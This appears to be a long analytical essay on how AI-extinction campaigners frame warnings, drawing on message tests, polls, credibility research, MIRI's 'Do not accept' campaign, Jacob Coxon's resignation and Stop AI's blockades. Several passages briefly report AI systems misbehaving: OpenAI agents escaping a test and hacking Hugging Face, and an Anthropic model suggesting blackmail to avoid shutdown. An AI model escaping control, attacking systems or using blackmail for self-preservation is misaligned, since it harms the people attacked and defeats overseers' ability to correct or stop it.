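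People who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the climate collapses within days, became much more worried about climate change but also thought extreme events less likely. The spectacle that makes a fictional disaster frightening may also make it hard to believe. People who picture *The Terminator* when they hear about dangerous AI could react the same way.

In four discussion groups in Britain and Germany, many people on both the left and the right were tired of generic photographs of climate marches. They also did not understand newer campaign jargon such as "divestment", and "AGI" is probably no clearer.

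### Tests of messages about AI

The evidence on AI itself is recent, and campaigning groups produced much of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), which argues against relying on extinction warnings, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. That consistency makes a fluke less likely, but a theme can rank low because of how its messages were worded. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, produced the paper with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, so the researchers make their living partly by advising on such messages.

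Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a bigger and stricter test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults, registered its plans in advance and measured their willingness to act on different AI harms, which is more relevant to a protest organiser than how worried they are. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum essay that draws on the trial, gives its advice in the title. It objects to few of the arguments about catastrophe and calls many of them unnerving, but argues that it matters whether there is evidence that they move people outside AI safety.

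American focus groups point to a similar order. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups can help show where an audience stops listening, but these are poor evidence that this order works better than another, because nobody randomly assigned similar people to hear the same story in a different order.

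*UK Compass*, a British survey from June 2026, found that only one of the frames it tested appealed to both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. That frame had nothing to do with danger and presented AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires' power over technology. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This supports the advice from the campaign against GM food to give people someone to blame.

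None of this proves that extinction warnings fail. The catastrophic headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested did make people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. But a warning can change what people believe about AI and still be less effective than a message about children at making them want to act. Campaigners who want a treaty on superintelligence may reasonably accept a weaker message if it recruits people to that cause.

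Companies can frame AI too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Those who read the good news became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI use. The public will see both kinds of message, and companies have far more money than protesters to spend on theirs.

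### Concern in the polls

By late 2026 most Americans were already uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

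The 73% who are concerned would be nearly two hundred million adults. Reporters in San Francisco counted two dozen protesters that autumn.

The way polls work helps explain the gap between concern and action. The interviewer brings up the subject, so even someone who has not thought about AI all year gives an answer. Saying they are "somewhat concerned" commits them to nothing, and they can say the same about inflation, crime and war without choosing between them. People who reject the idea that extinction from AI should be a global priority most often say that other problems matter more, and a question about concern does not show how people rank problems. Even someone who is sincerely frightened and ranks AI first among her worries may stay at home because she doubts that one more marcher would make any difference.

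People's expectations for their own lives are also milder than the headline figures. In February 2026 Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that 70% of 1,741 registered voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 25% expected the change to be positive and 43% expected it to be negative, which is about 30% of all the voters. In terms of Witte's model, many more people see a severe threat than feel personally at risk. Still, the same voters preferred rules to speed, even if it meant losing the lead to China.

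Question wording also affects support, though perhaps less than sceptics think. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on federal oversight of advanced AI, wording the question eight ways and often pairing each option with the strongest objection to it. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, a clear majority in every version. The institute campaigns for regulation, but this was a fairly tough test of support.

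The voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, which is awkward for protesters carrying "Don't build AGI" signs. The AI Policy Institute also reports that support for banning a data centre fell by nineteen points when pollsters offered one with mandatory safeguards as the alternative. Much of the support for stopping AI seems to come from people who want it controlled and had not yet heard another way to ask for that. They might respond better to PauseAI's full demand, a halt until developers can guarantee safety, than to "Don't build AGI".

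AI has not yet divided people by party as climate change has, which helps campaigners. The institute found negligible partisan differences. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) were surprised by the lack of polarisation in advanced democracies and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain it. If the backlash among climate sceptics came partly from party loyalty, frightening messages about AI may for now be less likely to provoke a backlash than those about the climate.

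### MIRI's "Do not accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI and the agency Don't Panic released a short film and a website with a frightening message for the general public. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. It thinks the public matters because elected politicians want to please their constituents. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that even unpopular measures are worth proposing because doing so brings them within the range of ideas people will discuss.

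The website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It tells visitors that AI companies have signed them up to a list of clauses, and follows each clause with the words "You don't have to accept this". Its picture is a close-up of a girl's eye with an X reflected in it. This was a sensible choice, because in the climate research people reacted more strongly to pictures of one or two people looking into the camera than to pictures of crowds.

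Several of the clauses supply parts of a fear appeal that a placard leaves out:

- "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." This makes the threat look likely and close. The evidence below it is the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.
- "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." Here is the severity, with a short argument that the last smarter species to arrive on Earth, humanity, took over the planet.
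- "You accept that we can't stop, because someone else might build it first." The site answers this with the Cold War, when bitter rivals agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a claim about efficacy, that stopping is possible because governments have done something like it before.

The second of these is stronger than its evidence supports. The site cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38–51 of every 100, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A 10% chance of everyone dying is appalling, but it does not make that outcome "very likely".

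Unlike the website, the film mostly lacks an argument. Within days, rcc, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected to it in *rcc's Shortform* (2026). rcc supports telling the public about extinction risk but doubts that the film will convince anyone new to the subject.

The first complaint was that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, and that viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for all AI. Another forum user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that "artificial superintelligence" more or less explains itself, and that people who don't follow AI news won't have heard of the renaming. He is probably right that the word is good enough for a film. People new to the subject can understand it more easily than "AGI", and can see that the danger is not today's chatbots.

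The more serious objection is that the film says superintelligence threatens everything we love but gives no reason why it would. rcc argued that an emotional appeal needs to connect the feeling to the action, so that people who feel bad about something coming act to prevent it. The film makes people feel bad about extinction and asks them to oppose superintelligence, but doesn't connect the two. The emotion can only persuade people that extinction would be bad, which they already thought.

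This is close to a diagnosis based on Witte's model. The film conveys that the threat is severe, but not that viewers are susceptible to it. The meta-analysis suggests that such messages work, but less well than messages that convey both.

Biddulph answered that the audience can supply the missing link, since plenty of people distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from *The Terminator*. rcc disagreed, saying that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which are very different from the Terminator. The Quinnipiac figure supports Biddulph, at least in America. If 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about human survival two months before the film appeared, most viewers had already made some connection between AI and extinction. That connection may not have been strong enough to make them act, and *The Day After Tomorrow* is a reason to doubt that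 one borrowed from a disaster film would be.

rcc pointed out that an advertisement usually gets viewers interested and then sends them somewhere to act, whereas this one sends them to a website just to hear the argument. rcc compared it to an advertisement claiming that scientists are trying to kill you, with a link for details, and asked who would follow the link. Biddulph thought many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later. Seth Herd, who also replied, thought almost any advertising was better than none, because if nobody advertises a danger, it looks as if nobody cares about it. He added that the basic idea is intuitive and that the Hugging Face attack had been in the news.

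Herd's point about silence is good, and it applies to marches too. But the cinema plan strengthens the objection about the website, because viewers can't click a link as they could at home and have to remember the address until the end of the main film.

An advertising campaign from earlier in 2026 avoided most of these problems. Its public face was Megan Garcia, who had sued technology companies after the death of her teenage son. The National (2026) reports that she had also testified before Congress and met the Pope. Viewers can see who suffered, whom Garcia blames and why, without needing any terms defined. But the campaign achieves this clarity by narrowing its subject, and rules that protect children from chatbots need not slow the development of superintelligence at all.

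On its action page, MIRI asks Americans to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will happen only if 100,000 people pledge. This condition is a clever response to low efficacy, because people can sign without worrying that few others will turn up. It doesn't address the second doubt, whether Congress would listen even to 100,000 people. The target is also a hundred times the highest estimate for the London march in November. Reaching it would take about one in every two thousand of the adults who, going by polls, are concerned.

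The three forum users had no audience data, but MIRI could collect some cheaply. It could show the film in a randomly chosen half of the cities on its list, then compare the number of pledges and letters to representatives from each half.

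## How warnings gain or lose credibility

Very few people who see a placard or a film about superintelligence can check the argument behind it, so they judge the people making it. Campaigners may lose a stranger's trust if a date they warned about passes uneventfully, if their pictures look like film posters, or if they seem to be paid or not to know the subject.

The source of a message can strongly affect how persuasive it is, at least for a while. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about atomic submarines, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that developed the first atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, trusted sources shifted a net 23% of students towards the article's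 position, and distrusted ones about 7%. A month later the gap had vanished, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Protesters can't count on this forgetting, because they keep reminding people who they are.

### When the date passes

People who have sat through false alarms may ignore the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found signs of this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. Other differences between the places could explain some of the extra deaths.

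For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads overnight, with advice from a computer program that sometimes warned of ice that never came. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both made their decisions worse, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. People decided better, and followed the advice more often, when the forecast also gave a probability. Although probabilities are harder to chant, this is a reason for AI campaigners to say "at least a 10% chance" rather than "AI will kill us".

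People can learn how far to trust a tornado forecaster because they find out within hours whether a warning was right. Predictions of global catastrophe take much longer to test. For *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse, and the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They argued that such failures make later warnings harder to believe. That is plausible, but counting failed predictions doesn't measure how much they reduce trust.

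Some warnings about AI have also failed to come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who is now one of the best-known people warning about extinction, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but five years later hospitals still needed many radiologists.

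Company leaders have also revised their forecasts about jobs. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei once said AI could replace half of white-collar jobs but has more recently called it a multiplier of jobs. Sam Altman said in 2026 that a "jobs apocalypse" was unlikely. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a protester whose placard quotes Amodei's old figure then has to defend a claim he has softened, and people who already suspected the warning was a sales pitch will become more suspicious.

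Other warnings also have deadlines that will soon pass. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who put her degree on hold, thinks AI could end humanity within two years. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If humanity is still here after those dates, neither will strictly have been wrong, because both said "could", but people will probably still quote their warnings as failed predictions.

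### Robots, pink vests and science fiction

A frightening picture can fail simply because people have seen it at the cinema. They know how to respond to a killer robot on a screen, which is to enjoy it and go home. A commentator writing in Fortune (2026) complained that after more than a decade of warnings about rogue AI, "the standard response was: science fiction". The next sentence of the article compared the present to a "Terminator-style scenario". Coxon did something similar on Fox News when he said that AI was "basically out of science fiction". The blog Legal Insurrection used the remark as the summary of an article by Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*

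Better Images of AI, a nonprofit project with a free picture library, has campaigned against this imagery since 2021. Its guide for picture editors, by Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte, advises against humanoid robots, glowing brains and references to science fiction. Such pictures give people false expectations of what AI is, and they make it look like an independent creature by leaving out the people who build it and profit from it. The second objection matters to protesters who want the public to blame companies. But the advice is less suited to conveying PauseAI's fear of an AI that acts independently of its makers, which a photograph of engineers in an office doesn't show.

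Survey evidence suggests that a reference to *The Terminator* doesn't always make a danger seem silly. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, though people who already dislike the idea of such weapons may choose to watch different films.

In August 2026, protesters in Bellevue, near Seattle, held a deliberately silly demonstration. GeekWire describes "AI agents" in hot pink vests dancing into the lobby of OpenAI's building with balloons and whistles, singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Someone on X called it possibly "the most unserious protest of all time", and the *New York Post* called it "cringeworthy". GeekWire's reporter considered the national coverage a win.

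The song referred to the Hugging Face attack of the month before, in which two OpenAI models reportedly carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in four days. The attack is among the best evidence AI protesters have ever had, but people who saw only the vests would not have learned about it.

Exaggeration is hard to resist because it often attracts an audience immediately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Any loss of trust would come later and more slowly, and would partly affect campaigners who had nothing to do with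 the title.

### Whether speakers seem to know the subject

Scientists sometimes avoid campaigning because they worry that it will damage their reputation for neutrality. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the group, he reported a finding, described a risk, weighed up policies, called for action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants. People found him about equally credible in every case except the last, where his credibility fell. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six cases.

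So an AI researcher can probably say "we should act" without losing credibility. The nuclear result suggests that a scientist risks more by proposing a remedy that people dislike or don't expect from him, and a call to shut down OpenAI might well be such a remedy. In Kotcher's experiment, the scientist only posted his views, so it didn't test how people judge a scientist they see with a megaphone or sitting in a doorway waiting for the police.

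Critics attacked Coxon's qualifications within two days of his resignation. An opinion article in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called him a 27-year-old entry-level employee without "an impressive technical background". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, rated his technical ability more highly. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accused Coxon of taking part in a media strategy but called him "the real thing technically", with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

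Skill at training AI models doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, and it isn't clear who would be. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Yet in a survey cited on MIRI's website, more than a third of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Both can be true, because a danger can be real without being imminent, and one version of the survey's question asked about the next 100 years. A campaigner who quotes only one of them leaves out information the audience would want.

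The Daily Wire raised a better objection, that Coxon never explained how AI would get from hacking one website to killing everybody. It added that most critical infrastructure in America is physically cut off from the internet. This objection is about the argument, so it would be just as good whatever Coxon's age or position.

### The $30 offer in Chapel Hill

On 2 September 2026 Altman spoke at a meeting of the G20, a group of large economies, at the Carolina Inn in Chapel Hill, beside the University of North Carolina (UNC). Protesters marched to the inn from the Old Well, a campus landmark. ABC11's *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (2026) counted about 150 of them, while *UNC Students and Activists Protest AI-Focused G20 Event at the Carolina Inn* (Taylor, 2026) put the number in the hundreds. The protesters made as much noise as they could to imitate a large data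 centre.

*College Kids Paid To Protest OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Stoll, 2026), published in The Daily Wire, then accused students of protesting for money. It reported that flyers on campus had offered students $30 and a ready-made sign if they turned up at 9:30 that morning. A student told Stoll that he had seen the flyers about a week before the protest and that they were gone after a day or two. She called the number on them, but nobody answered and there seemed to be no voicemail.

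That is all the evidence for the offer. Stoll goes further in her headline and first sentence, stating as fact that some protesters were paid, but she names nobody who paid or was paid. She noticed that the people protesting against Altman were mostly clean-cut, college-aged men, some of whom seemed to have come between classes, but that is to be expected on a university campus on a Wednesday morning.

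Nobody has established who put up the flyers. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, several student groups organised the protest. Isabelle Lynn of Sunrise UNC, one of those groups, spoke to reporters about the university's support for AI. There seems to be no published reply about the flyers from her or any other organiser, and Stoll doesn't report asking for one. A public notice, NCEJN's *Protest against the G20 Innovation Ministerial*, invited people to the Old Well at ten o'clock, half an hour later than the time on the flyers, which weakly suggests that whoever wrote the flyers was acting separately.

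The pay offered on the flyers is a slightly better hint about who made them. SideHusl's *Getting paid to protest* describes a company called Crowds on Demand that pays between $150 and $500 for most in-person events. The Chapel Hill protest lasted about two hours, so the flyers' offer came to about $15 an hour. Adam Swart, who runs the company, says that clients want people who reflect well on them, and "You don't get that for $15 an hour". The flyers look more like the work of an amateur, who could have been an enthusiast with a few hundred dollars, a prankster, or someone who wanted the protesters to look paid.

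The last of these is plausible. Putterman (2020), in *No, this Craigslist ad for paid ‘anti-Trump’ protesters is phony*, traced an advertisement for paid protesters to an old photograph in which someone had changed "Pro-Trump" to "Anti-Trump". The Chapel Hill flyers are better supported, since a student says he saw them on the wall, but he could not have told from seeing them who was responsible for them.

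Most of the people reporters interviewed had their own reasons to be there. A former student told Quiroz-Gutierrez that data centre developers promise hundreds of jobs that disappear once the building is up. A retired faculty member told ABC11 that she feared for people's pension funds if the AI boom collapsed. Stoll herself met a man who was worried about fireflies. A few students may still have come for $30, but they probably made little difference to the size of the crowd.

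No evidence connects the flyers with PauseAI or anyone else who warns about extinction, either, but suspicion can still spread to these groups and people. In survey experiments reported in *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Edward Walker and Andrew Le found that people who learned that a company had set up a fake grassroots group came to trust advocacy groups in general less.

### "This was an op"

Coxon resigned six days after the Chapel Hill protest, and commentators soon called the whole alarm about AI "manufactured". Leslie Eastman's article about T-shirts and marching robots appeared on 21 September. The Daily Wire had already published the fullest version of the charge in an opinion article: "This was an op — there's no question about it."

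It pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for five months at most. His X account had been almost unused before the post, which went on to get more than 150 million views. Within fifteen minutes of the post, senior staff at three groups that campaign for AI regulation had reposted it. All three have links to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, on his donations. The fund's recommendations included over $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project, $516,000 for Encode AI, and $2 million for the AI Policy Institute, the sister organisation of the third group. The supposed motive was regulatory capture, in which a company welcomes rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself.

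The grants are real, and the fund and its recipients publish them. They are worth bearing in mind when reading the AI Policy Institute's polls, including the one on federal oversight. The fifteen minutes are much weaker evidence, because people who work full time on AI regulation would repost a resignation like Coxon's very quickly whoever paid their salaries.

The theory also requires Anthropic to have arranged for its own researcher to accuse it of gambling with people's lives, a few months before it sold shares to the public. The Daily Wire admits that this looks like self-sabotage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies that week as "in full panic" because the public disliked AI and despised data centres. It said they had been worried even before the Anthropic insiders spoke up. Companies in that position might still want regulation, but arranging such an accusation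 would be a strange way to seek it.

There is better evidence that Coxon planned his exit with help. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears are sincere, but that he belonged to an organised network of people who shared them before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he timed his exit deliberately. Later in September, the news site Pirate Wires cited anonymous sources in reporting that a public relations firm called DEY. had booked his interviews, in a post copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026). One source added that the firm had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

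Hiring a publicist is normal, and the companies Coxon criticises employ many. But he had said on Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with any third party. If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at best misleading, and it harms him more than hiring the firm could have, because his warning depends on people trusting his account of what colleagues tell him in private.

Money buys attention for warnings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on people who make such content. A fellowship in Berkeley required its members to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. This spending is small beside the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch, a critic of stories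 about long-term AI risk, says the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research. On the other side, political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI are well funded and call the campaigners "doomers".

Sponsorship does not guarantee agreement. Hank Green, whose science channel made a paid episode with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are too cosy with the companies, while other critics worry that campaigners are promoting the companies' interests too loudly.

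Sympathetic observers, as well as opponents, can be suspicious about a protest's funding. Sloan, who had admired the precise demand of the Stop the AI Race march in July, asked who had paid for the band. Organisers could allay much of this suspicion by publishing who paid for what before anyone asks.

### Warnings from inside the companies

A speaker who argues against his own interest is more persuasive than one who argues for it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), in which a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts had too much power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they had too little. According to Goertzel, Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The Daily Wire pointed out that he may still own shares in OpenAI, so he may not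 have given up his whole financial stake in AI.

This doesn't explain why Coxon drew so many more readers than earlier insiders. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their view counts. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, got 6.1 million views when he resigned in May 2024 with a very similar message. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team got about a million in February 2026. Coxon, who was junior to Leike, passed 100 million within days.

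Lichtenberg's explanation is that by September the public had turned against data centres and was ready to listen. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so a hundred million views are evidence about the audience but not about whether Coxon is right.

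The replies from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both still worked for the company and had little to gain from antagonizing it. But they had shared an employer and a field with Coxon, so agreement among the three is much weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

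A week later, PauseAI UK cited Hubinger's estimate at a protest at Downing Street. IBTimes UK dates the protest to Wednesday 16 September, a day later than Foot's report does, and says in its subheading that experts remain split on how likely the danger is and when it might come. The group, which had once consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind, could now cite the head of a research team at one of the companies it wanted to stop. Being able to cite him was probably the most useful thing the protesters could have had for persuading a passer-by inclined to think they were cranks.

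The estimate lost some of its qualifications when it was repeated. Hubinger had written that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, which he thought might arise once AI could improve itself. The shorter time frame in Foot's article seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. This combination is more alarming than what Hubinger said, and its deadline comes six years earlier. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk over the roughly four years to the end of 2030 is about 2.6% a year.

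According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among the employees who had already signed the July petition for a way to slow AI, so the wish for a slower pace isn't confined to junior staff like Coxon. The petition only asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, so signing it didn't commit anyone to Hubinger's estimate. Insiders deserve a hearing because they have used models that outsiders can't test, but that also means outsiders can't check what they say.

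### How a correct warning can look wrong

A warning that AI could cause human extinction can be alarming and still correct, but many people dismiss such warnings as alarmist. The envoy for one international AI summit complained of "alarmist discourse". These warnings are also unusually hard to check afterwards, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one.

Suppose Hubinger is exactly right and the risk of human extinction over ten years is 10%. Then there is a 90% chance that everyone is still here in September 2036 and that somebody cites his post to show he was wrong. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to credit him, so he could have the odds right and never be seen to be right.

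A quiet decade should change people's minds a little. Take someone who is undecided between Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%, and gives each an even chance of being the true risk. If Hubinger is right, the probability of a quiet decade is 0.9, and if the sceptic is right it is 0.999. After ten quiet years, the probability that Hubinger was right is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47.

His credibility has fallen only from 50% to 47%. If he had said 90% instead of 10%, the same calculation would be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), and his credibility would have fallen from 50% to 9%. Uneventful years are much stronger evidence against people who were nearly certain of disaster by a given date than against people who gave it one chance in ten. A decade without superintelligence would not affect the credibility of MIRI's claim that superintelligence "will very likely kill everyone", because the claim can be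 tested only if somebody builds it.

A crank can also announce a 10% chance of doom without ever being proved wrong, so it makes sense to look at what else a warner has predicted. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events should see about ten of them happen, and if none do, the numbers were too high. The steps leading to a disaster are also easier to check than the disaster itself. People who said that AI agents would break out of a test and attack other computers heard for years that this was science fiction, and in July 2026 it happened. That supports the early part of their argument but gives much less support to the later part, where the agents defeat everyone who tries to stop them. Hubinger has also said that AI is getting better at improving AI faster than Anthropic expected, and outsiders can compare that claim with published results each year without waiting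 until 2036.

A correct warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it. If governments agreed on a pause and nothing terrible followed, many people would conclude that the pause had been unnecessary. Programmers spent years before January 2000 repairing the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, and people have called it a false alarm ever since.

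## Blockades, hunger strikes and violence

People who are certain a warning is right and see everyone ignoring it may decide that marching is not enough. Wynd Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, then joined Stop AI, the Oakland group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, and helped block OpenAI's doors. In November 2025 she told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked the reporters what they would do. She later went to jail for the blockade.

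Activists with the same fear have acted on it in very different ways, which critics often lump together. Nearly all have kept to lawful protest, such as marches and pickets. A few have broken the law without hurting anyone, by blocking a door or refusing to leave an office. At least three men have gone on hunger strike, which is legal and endangers only the person fasting. None of the protest groups supports violence, which here includes threats and arson, but two young men who had some contact with the groups are accused of it.

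A small group has reasons to escalate. Two dozen people with placards seldom make the evening news, and disruption improves their chances. Getting arrested or fasting also shows commitment, which doesn't require large numbers. Someone who goes hungry for a month almost certainly believes what he says, which is not true of everyone who signs a petition. But a fast is evidence only of sincerity, since people have starved themselves for bad causes too. Disruption may also take up so much of the target's money or time that it would rather give in than hold out. This works best when the target has little to lose by conceding, and AI companies would have a lot to lose, since they think they are building one of the most valuable products in history.

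### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner started Stop AI after a falling-out with PauseAI. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law, which PauseAI does not allow. Reichstadter had used similar tactics for other causes. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), in 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's offices over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

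From October 2024 to February 2025 the group repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On 22 February members chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them, while Kirchner said through a megaphone that the company should not exist. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, then cited them and cut the chain when they refused.

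KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* notes that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Reichstadter had said that the protesters had a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", but the chain is unlikely to have kept anyone from working. A weekday blockade would probably not have achieved much more, because engineers can work elsewhere and companies train their models in data centres, often far from their offices. Blocking an office can therefore slow AGI only indirectly, by getting attention.

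Attention is more useful when the law-breaking itself shows the grievance. When Black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960, anybody who saw the photographs could understand what was wrong with the rule they were breaking. Stop AI did not object to the trespass law it broke, so a passer-by could see that some people opposed OpenAI but had to hear Kirchner on his megaphone to learn why. In an interview outside the building that month, Kirchner said that OpenAI was "literally building Skynet in there", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

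Other protesters have since chosen a working day. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington on Monday 10 August 2026 and were hauled out after two hours. "Storming" suggests force, but the summary under the headline describes only an occupation. A hurried reader could easily mistake non-violent law-breaking for an attack.

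### The subpoena and the trial

Defendants in an American criminal trial can call witnesses, so the arrests gave Stop AI a legal way to summon Sam Altman. The three defendants, Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner, wanted him to testify that he was knowingly endangering humanity. On 3 November 2025, Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man jumped up from the audience with a subpoena. The moderator blocked the man's way, security staff led him off, and somebody passed the subpoena to the theatre's staff.

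The man was an investigator for the city's Public Defender's Office, although what he did looked like an activist's stunt. The office said he had served Altman with the subpoena lawfully, The Express Tribune reported. The event made national news, and no one from Stop AI broke the law that evening, but there would have been no subpoena without the earlier blockades.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. A judge first left the decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn said her legal team hoped to issue it again. There seems to be no report that Altman testified.

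The defendants admitted blocking the business and went to court to publicise their cause. Kaufmyn, the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco, planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. If a judge allows this defence, the jury hears evidence about the harm, which in this case would have been evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Stop AI had promised a trial in which, for the first time in history, "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat".

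The defence is hard for protesters to establish. In California the defendant must have acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. American judges often rule that political protesters had legal alternatives, such as voting, lobbying or picketing. Kaufmyn's case was weaker than most on this point, because the police had offered the group a lawful place to protest a few feet away.

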